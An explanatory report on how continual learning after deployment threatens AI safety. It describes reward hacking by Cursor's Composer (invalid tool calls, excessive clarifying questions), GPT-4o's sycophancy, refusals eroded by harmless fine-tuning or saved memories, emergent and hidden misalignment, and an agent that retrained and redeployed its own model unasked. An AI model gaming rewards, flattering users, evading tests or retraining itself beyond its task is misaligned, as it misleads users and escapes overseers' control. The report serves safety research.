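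The whole cycle takes about five hours. It needs a lot of data because individual reactions are unreliable. For instance, a programmer might delete a good edit after changing plans.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful for a product, but they are weak evidence for C2 because the first two measures are probably close to what Cursor was rewarding. An edit with a security hole that the user overlooks stays in the code and counts as a success.

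Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking, which means earning a better reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The first arose because Cursor's software discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so these calls never earned a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

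The other hack looked more like good behaviour, because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. The reward kept favouring questions over risky edits no matter how many questions Composer asked, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

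Learning caused both faults. It also helped to remove them, but only after people had found the mistakes in the reward. Until then, every update could have made the faults worse.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in real use than in simulations, but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so their complaints serve as bug reports. This is convincing for broken tool calls, because the user gets no result. It is less convincing for faults that users enjoy, which they are unlikely to report, and for clarifying questions, because each one may seem reasonable and the fault is visible only in the overall rate.

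### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The company also found that ChatGPT's memories of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they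 did so in general.

A made-up example shows how an informative signal can have this effect. Someone asks ChatGPT whether to leave a secure job for a weak business idea. The table gives the rewards for two possible answers, depending on how much user ratings count.

| Answer | Primary reward | Reward from ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
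| Explains the weaknesses | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Praises the idea | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

With these numbers, training favours flattery over the honest answer once ratings count for more than about 43% of the total. Ratings can still help catch other faults, such as answers that don't address the question.

OpenAI's checks before release did not test specifically for sycophancy. The updated model did well on general tests of behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so if people rate flattery highly, both would favour it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

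The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from its monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This change reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for roughly five days.

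This supports C1, since OpenAI noticed in three days of use a fault that its tests had missed. But learning had helped produce the fault, and the two remedies, changing the instructions and restoring older weights, involved no further learning.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give far more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should improve the learning signal but also slow it down. A user can rate praise for a business idea immediately but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. Developers who want both C2 and quick repairs will often face this trade-off.

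### What Microsoft said about Tay

Writers often cite Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, as the classic example of a system that learned bad behaviour from its users. Microsoft designed it to talk like a young American and released it to study conversation. Within hours it was posting racist messages. Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 of its tweets and suspended the experiment, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016).

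Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that some people had exploited "a vulnerability in Tay" in a coordinated attack. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. The Hacker News reports that people produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which would work even on a chatbot that never learned anything. Tay composed others itself, and learning may have contributed to those.

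Tay is therefore weak evidence about continual learning in particular. Microsoft dealt with the fault by switching the chatbot off.

### When an update fails to remove the fault

Even an accurate reward may not identify what a model did wrong. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one job and receive a single reward at the end. If it once calls a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the job, the mistake hardly affects the reward, and training does little to correct it.

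Cursor tried to solve this with more precise feedback when training Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint just before the model's mistake. If the model chose the wrong tool, for example, the hint could list the tools that exist, which makes the model less likely to choose wrongly. The training program then adjusts the weights so that, at that step only, the model's choices without the hint move closer to its choices with it. Cursor used this method for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication. But somebody still has to identify the mistake and write a suitable hint.

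Fixing one reward hack doesn't prevent others. Composer 2.5 found more sophisticated ones while training on artificial tasks, some of which required it to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, it worked out part of the deleted code from a file left over from an earlier check of the code. Cursor detected these hacks with AI agents that monitor training. Because the hacks arose on artificial tasks, learning from real use is not the only source of reward hacking.

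Rare faults are particularly hard to correct by learning from use. If a fault occurs once in a million runs, a company with a million runs a month will see about one example a month at most. Cursor's method needs large batches of data to improve even common behaviour, so one example would have little effect. The developer can write more examples and train on those, but artificial situations are hard to make realistic. Continual learning is therefore better suited to frequent, visible faults than to a single disastrous action.

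Feedback may also arrive more slowly as agents take on longer jobs. In March 2026, Composer's users typically responded within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. They think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge finished work.

### Which developers update weights from use

Many developers learn from use in the broad sense that they collect feedback and train later versions on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Updating a model every few hours while people are using it is much less common. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's released models did not learn from their conversations and changed only through separate updates. Transformer described leading models the same way at about the same time.

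Some researchers expected this to change quickly. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But in May, AISI's report on oversight still described models that keep updating their weights between conversations as a future possibility. Leading developers probably still release frozen models and replace them periodically, but outsiders can't easily check because companies disclose little about how often they update a model.

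Cursor is the clearest exception, although it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. SpaceX, a larger AI developer, has bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. In July 2026 SpaceX's AI unit released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). On 1 December, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that SpaceX had renamed the coding tool Grok Build. It is unclear whether the five-hour updates have continued under SpaceX, or whether SpaceX uses them for its Grok models.

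## Why a test of today's model does not cover the updated one

C4, the last premise in the argument for continual learning, is that an update changes nothing else that matters. A programmer who corrects the sales tax calculation in a shop's software can usually look up which other parts of the program use it. A developer who updates a model can't, because a model has no separate part for each ability. Each update in Cursor's five-hour cycle adjusts all the weights, including the ones that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

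### How new training overwrites old training

A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at tasks it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) attributes this to interference, since the weights that change for the new task are often ones that the older tasks rely on. The training program measures errors only on the examples it is given, so it makes changes that improve the answers to those examples even if they make other answers worse.

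Suppose a toy model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. When it receives a dangerous request, it adds them and refuses if the total is above 0.5. When it sorts invoices, it uses only w₁, and it makes the fewest mistakes if w₁ is 0. At first w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2, so the total is 1 and the model refuses. Training on invoices moves w₁ towards 0 and does not change w₂. Once w₁ falls to 0.3, the model starts complying with dangerous requests, although none of the invoices involved danger. The training program measures only mistakes with invoices, so the developer sees only steady progress.

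The same can happen in real models because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nothing separates the weights that produce refusals from those that hold other abilities.

Forgetting is less severe than it used to be. In a February 2026 talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan explains that large models have more capacity, so the tasks they learn interfere less with one another. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training. But a network that kept everything it had learned could not learn much else, so developers have to trade stability against the ability to learn.

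### Harmless data that weakened refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that safety training can be lost this way. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets that developers commonly used to make models more helpful. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many received a 5, the most harmful score.

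| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (instructions with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

After one pass of training on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to about 105 of the 330 instructions, up from 18. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The models may have lost what they learned in safety training, or training them to be helpful may have made them more helpful with all requests, including those they should refuse.

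Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected categories, so a tester who checked only the others would have underestimated the damage. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse.

These models are now old, and the experiment resembles a customer adapting a finished model more than a developer preparing a new version with its own safety data mixed in, so the percentages don't predict what an update to a current product would do. But the problem has also occurred with a newer model. Chan describes how a researcher, Jack Morris, largely undid the post-training of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b by training it on a small collection of web text.

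### Harmless memories with the same effect

Systems that store notes instead of changing their weights have a similar problem. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out ordinary tasks and save short lessons from them. They then gave the agents harmful tasks, along with the three most relevant lessons at each step. On one benchmark of web tasks, the share of harmful tasks the agent carried out rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, although no weights had changed and every saved lesson came from a harmless task.

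The researchers checked whether longer prompts were the cause by replacing the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful tasks, almost the same as at the start. The content of the lessons seems to have mattered because they explained how to get things done but never when to decline. Lessons about refusing reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

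This weakens one argument for text memories, that overseers can read them. In this experiment, each note was harmless by itself, and a reviewer who read all of them could easily have approved them.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it had saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The share of these requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

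The same researchers studied models that train on problems they generate themselves. They tested two of these models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. A gradual decline is hard to catch by comparing each version with the one before, as Cursor does. If each update lowered a model's refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, most tests would not detect the change. But with an update every five hours, the rate would fall by about 43 points over 90 days (432 updates), even if every version passed its comparison.

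### A narrow fault that spreads

In the experiments described so far, further training mostly made models lose something they had learned. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that it can also give a model broad new faults. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

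The researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. They called this behavior emergent misalignment. A model trained in the same way on secure code did not show it.

How often the model gave misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. The 20% is therefore a poor estimate of how the model would behave in general, but even 6% is a lot for a model whose training covered only code.

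OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and looked for its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced it, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after training, and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from its pre-training data what malicious characters are like, and that training on bad answers strengthened that persona as a whole.

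In an experiment closer to an ordinary update, they trained a model on real coding tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### When the usual tests miss it

Wang and colleagues also found that after a model was trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove all the misalignment their tests detected. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later showed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that such repairs can hide the misalignment instead of removing it.

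Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on various mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 25.0% when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python text, which made the prompts look more like the training data. With this instruction, some misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. Models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations could still misbehave when a prompt looked like code.

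A developer who checked for side effects with the standard questions would have approved these models. If the product were a coding assistant, its users would constantly write the kind of prompt that triggers the fault.

Attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment in other models have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and tested them with 240 unfinished sentences, using two runs for most comparisons. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs, and three more did so in one. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

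Stopping training early depends on a test that detects the fault when it first appears, and the results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that detecting it then may be difficult. Schreiber and Goldstein's follow-up had mixed results. When they used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of the two large models whose training they had stopped early did about as badly as the fully trained version.

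Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison in November 2026, with eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions from the same field as the training data. If r is how often a model showed a behaviour before training and r′ is how often it did afterwards, they calculated

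Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives Δ = 0.5, which is halfway from the model's starting point to the worst possible result. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It had no clear relationship with model size, although all of these models were smaller than the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found most susceptible.

Training on insecure code had little effect on most open-weight models in either study. In the later study, the models trained on it gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions but became noticeably more discriminatory (Δ = 0.18). Models with identical scores on those questions often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed.

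The results at both ends of the range should be read with some caution. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be ordinary mistakes. The training method may have reached too little of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture to affect the model much. The researchers trained each combination only once and relied on AI judges.

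In most of these experiments, researchers chose faulty training data on purpose, which no developer would do for a real update. But learning from use can bring in faulty data by accident, such as edits with security holes that Composer's users overlook. It is unclear whether that happens often enough to cause any wider change in the model's behavior.

### A proof that tests can't cover the next update

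Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that black-box testing before an update cannot guarantee that a model will stay aligned afterwards, even if the tester can ask unlimited questions.

They start with a set of forbidden pairs (x, y), where x is a request and y is an answer the model must never give to it. A model f is aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in the set. The developer then makes one gradient update on some dataset V:

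θ_new = θ − α × ∇L(θ; V)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, α is the step size and L is the error on V. The sign is negative because this update reduces an error, whereas the formula for learning from rewards increases a reward. A model is robust if it remains aligned after this update, whatever the step size. The theorem states that an aligned model is not necessarily robust, and that no amount of questioning can determine whether it is. This holds for practically any set of forbidden pairs and any V, including entirely harmless data.

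A model with two weights, f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x, is enough to show why. The developer updates it on one example, with input 1 and target 2, using the loss ½(f(1) − 2)² and a step size of 0.1. The table compares two versions of this model.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (w₁, w₂) before the update | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) |
| Output for input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in w₁, which is 0.1 × w₂ | +0.1 | +1 |
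| Change in w₂, which is 0.1 × w₁ | +0.1 | +0.01 |
| Weights after the update | (1.1, 1.1) | (1.1, 10.01) |
| Output for input 1 after the update | 1.21 | 11.01 |

Before the update, both versions return every input unchanged, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. The update affects them differently because the change in each weight depends on the size of the other. In version B, w₂ is 10, so the update changes w₁ by a large amount, and w₂ then multiplies that change by about 10 in the output.

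For any two weights whose product is 1, the output for input 1 after this update is

1.01 + 0.1 × (w₁² + w₂²)

Tests before the update reveal only the product of the weights, but the effect of the update depends on the sum of their squares, which can be any number from 2 upwards. If outputs above 10 are forbidden, version B breaks the rule after the update, while version A does not.

In large networks, many more combinations of weights produce the same outputs. If W₁ and W₂ are matrices (tables of weights) instead of single numbers, then (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁ for every invertible matrix A. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of spare weights.

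### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows that models like version B can exist, but not that they are common. Bakman and colleagues demonstrated the effect in two real language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, using fragile versions they built on purpose. They list whether ordinary training produces such models as an open question.

The results for the unmodified models in the same experiments are mildly reassuring. The original Llama model answered a set of harmful requests safely 97.5% of the time before a single update on 32 harmless examples and 97.3% afterwards. The fragile version's rate fell from 95.4% to 8.5%. However, it still answered safely 92.3% of the time after an update on mathematics problems, and the drop did not appear when the step size was one tenth as large.

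Only the models in the proof are exactly indistinguishable. A thorough enough test might have distinguished the fragile language models from the originals, though Bakman and colleagues reply that someone building such a model could prepare it for any fixed set of test questions. The result, like the earlier proof about undetectable backdoors, therefore matters most when a company can't trust its model's supplier.

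The theorem also does not rule out two kinds of check. A tester can examine the updated model, but this shows only how it behaves until the next update. An auditor with white-box access can inspect the weights. The table above is enough to identify version B as the risky one, but in a model with billions of weights it is much harder to know what to look for.

### Safety methods that assume a frozen model

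Without a guarantee that test results carry over from one version to the next, a developer has to test every version. A company that updates its model every five hours and wants 10,000 clean trials for each version would need 4.3 million trials every 90 days, compared with 10,000 if the model stayed frozen. Work by people is even harder to repeat for each version. METR's Hugging Face investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, and a model updated every five hours would go through about 134 versions in that time.

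Chan argues this is a problem for safety work in general. Developers normally test a model before release and publish the results in a system card, also called a model card. The card describes a fixed model, and the tests behind it are too expensive to run continually. The reinforcement learning that developers use to make models helpful and harmless is also a large and expensive part of post-training, so they can't repeat it after every small change.

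Cheaper tests that run all the time could cause a different problem. A model that keeps learning while testers examine it may learn to pass their tests, especially if it learns from the test conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a model that becomes more cautious whenever questions are formal and systematic, as testers' questions tend to be.

The 2026 post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says developers would lose a "last-mover advantage" if models kept learning after deployment. Safety training now comes near the end of a model's development, and little can change the weights afterwards. A model that learns in use goes through another stage of training after that, on data from its users and tasks. Some developers also remove dangerous information from the pre-training data so that a model never learns it, but this would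 protect less if the model could learn the same information while working.

Another reason agents that learn through memories are difficult to test in advance is that realistic memories are hard to invent. After several months in an office, an agent's memory might record a dispute with a supplier, the compromise that followed and the exceptions people made later. Testers can invent a memory of the same size, but it is much harder to make its events follow from each other as they would in a real workplace. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be good enough if memories are readable and limited in how far they can change the agent.

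Chan also suggests that if researchers solved continual learning in the right way, a model could keep its basic values while changing its other beliefs, much as people revise their opinions about the news without giving up the rules of logic. Tests of those values might then stay reliable for longer.

### Three ways an agent's values might change

The post suggests three ways that learning after release could change an agent's goals as well as its knowledge. The evidence for them varies widely.

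The best-supported reason is that the developer doesn't control how the model generalises from what it learns at work. During ordinary training, a company can remove tasks that encourage bad habits. But an agent that learns at work is rewarded for doing well at whatever job it has, and some jobs reward bad behaviour. The paper compares this to employees who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

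The emergent misalignment experiments show that what a model learns from one kind of task can affect how it handles others, and the memory experiments show that harmless work can weaken refusals. Shao and colleagues found something closer to a change of aims when they gave agents records of past cases in which certain actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of test cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated those actions at the expense of the user or the business. One customer service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote the records, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice.

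The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical case in which a model might unlearn refusals in the same way. Suppose 100 people object when a coding assistant refuses to explain a security flaw. Of these, 95 are professionals with a good reason to ask, and five are attackers. All 100 are satisfied if the assistant gives in, so a reward based on user satisfaction would teach it to give in every time.

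An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. The post calls this value systematization, a term from the researcher Richard Ngo for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Some people, for instance, start from ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that only total welfare matters. An agent told to be both helpful and honest might find that the two conflict, decide that one always comes first, and record that decision for use in later conversations.

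The case for this second route rests mainly on analogies with human philosophers and on arguments about what would be useful to a capable agent. The paper acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its view on whether agents will reflect on their goals. It also says that some reflection would be desirable, and that readable reasoning and memories would make worrying changes easier to notice.

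In the third route, a goal spreads from one agent to another. If many copies of an agent share a memory, a goal that one copy writes there could influence all the others. The researcher Alex Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread this way, because an agent with that desire has a reason to pass it on.

Cases collected by Adele Lopez provide some evidence for an indirect version. Chatbots that had taken on a certain kind of persona persuaded users to post prompts online that would bring out the same persona in other chats. Spread through a shared memory would not depend on people posting prompts. The post presents this mostly as a forecast, though it notes that some coding agents already share a file of instructions while working on the same task. Readable memories may not help much here, because text files are also much easier to copy than weights.

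### An agent that retrained its own model

All these concerns assume that the developer at least knows when the model has changed. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by Irregular, which studies the security of AI systems, described experiments in which an agent updated a model without being asked to. The researchers used two copies of the same open-weight model. One ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that translated plain English into an invented query language.

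The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers from the application and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent identified the model as the cause, trained it further and deployed the new version. Because the application and the agent used the same model, this also replaced the model that would run the agent in future.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fault they could fix instead. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task suggested it, but they sometimes failed to complete the update. The agent had everything it needed, including the ability to release a new model, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen in an ordinary company.

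The updates had side effects that C4 rules out. In one demonstration, the new model had absorbed sensitive information and could repeat it without access to the original source. In another, it no longer refused something it had learned to refuse. Both changes affected every service that used the model. A company that repeats its safety tests only when its own staff release a new version would not have tested either model.

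## Keeping a changing system predictable and auditable

If a company updates its model every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, it produces 1,752 checkpoints a year. During a 30-day audit, the model would change 144 times. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving every checkpoint for a year would take about 3.5 petabytes.

Suppose each update has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful change that the company's tests miss, independently of the other updates. The chance of at least one such change in a year is then

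1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁷⁵² ≈ 0.83

| Update schedule | Versions a year | Storage for all of them | Chance of at least one missed harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 3,504 terabytes | 83% |
| Daily | 365 | 730 terabytes | 31% |
| Weekly | 52 | 104 terabytes | 5% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 8 terabytes | 0.4% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the true risk per update. That risk probably differs between the rows, because a quarterly update may contain as much new learning as 438 five-hour ones. Updates also aren't fully independent, since a flawed reward can push all of them in the same direction. But with so many updates, even a small risk per update adds up. To bring the yearly chance down to 5% with five-hour updates, a company would have to reduce the risk per update to about 1 in 34,000.

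### Holding important weights in place

One way to make updates safer is to limit how far they can move the weights that earlier abilities depend on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a method for this called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Ordinary training minimises only the error on the new task, L_new. EWC adds a penalty:

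L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θ*ᵢ is its value before the update, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from its old value. Fᵢ estimates how important the weight is to the old task, based on how sharply the old task's error would rise if the weight changed. λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights.

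In the earlier toy model, w₁ starts at 0.8 and w₂ at 0.2, and the model refuses a dangerous request if their sum is above 0.5. Training on invoices pulls w₁ towards 0. If the error on invoices is ½w₁², training with EWC settles at

w₁ = 0.8 × λF₁ / (1 + λF₁)

With λF₁ = 1, w₁ stops at 0.4, the sum is 0.6 and the model still refuses. With λF₁ = 0.25, w₁ falls to 0.16 and the model complies. A very large λF₁ would protect the refusals but prevent the model from learning much about invoices.

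Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC by training a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks. When they penalised changes to all weights equally, it remembered the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With EWC it learned many tasks in a row, and its error rate rose only modestly. A replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting, though learning of new tasks was slightly worse.

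EWC has been less successful at preserving the safety training of language models, as the experiments below show. This may be because it treats each weight separately. In the toy model, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would sort invoices perfectly and still produce refusals, but EWC does not push w₂ away from 0.2.

### Replaying safety examples

A developer can also keep examples from earlier training and mix them into each update. Training the toy model on dangerous requests as well as invoices can reach the solution that EWC misses, because raising w₂ reduces the error on the dangerous requests.

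Alssum and colleagues compared six methods for preserving safety training, including EWC and several kinds of replay. They first trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless data. They used another model to measure how often the fine-tuned Llama gave unsafe answers to three sets of harmful requests.

The most reliable method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before the update, the developer stores some harmful requests x along with z, the safe model's scores for each possible next token. During the update, the training program adds the penalty λ‖f(x) − z‖² to the loss, which grows as the new model's scores f(x) move away from the stored ones.

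| Training method | Unsafe answers after maths training | Maths problems solved | Unsafe answers after code training | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

For the maths training, DER needed only 250 stored examples alongside 5,000 maths problems. When 10% of the maths training data was harmful, the model trained with DER gave unsafe answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3%.

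A method called Learning without Forgetting avoided most of these mistaken refusals. It keeps the network's internal activity on the new data close to what it was before the update, and uses no stored safety examples. With 10% harmful data, the model gave unsafe answers 2.7% of the time and wrongly refused 3.0% of harmless requests. With 20% harmful data, unsafe answers rose to 55.6%.

These are large improvements with small drawbacks, but the experiments used small models and a single round of fine-tuning after safety training, and they measured the behaviour the replayed examples were meant to protect. A developer can't replay examples of a problem nobody has thought of. Dubiński and colleagues also found that training on good examples can hide misalignment from the usual tests without removing it.

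### Leaving out the riskiest training examples

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tried to preserve safety without storing any safety examples. They calculated the size of each new training example's gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example would change the model's weights. Examples with large gradients damaged safety training the most. Many of these called for very short answers, while the model had learned to give long ones.

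Their method trains on the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, averaged over the four stages.

| Model | All examples | Random 20% | Selected 20% | EWC |
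|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 14.1% |

The random samples show that training on less data explains only part of the improvement. Selecting examples this way had little effect on average task performance for the Llama model and improved it for the other two, but took 51% more computation. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points for the Llama model.

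This method may conflict with the purpose of continual learning. The most useful examples for correcting a fault are often those where the model's answer is furthest from the right one. These tend to have large gradients, so the filter might discard them. Bach and colleagues tested whether models could learn new subjects but did not test whether they could unlearn specific faults.

### Measuring drift

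None of these methods guarantees that a model will keep its good behaviour, so developers also have to measure drift. Comparing two test scores is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently even when its weights haven't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, approaches this the way one would check a laboratory scale, by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known mass.

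To check whether the results were repeatable, every question was put to the same model twice. One set of questions tested whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. The share of good answers on this set typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds, although the model had not changed.

Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of training answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows how much the share of good answers about resources and influence fell in Qwen3.5-9B, compared with a version trained only on correct medical advice.

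| Harmful share of the training data | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

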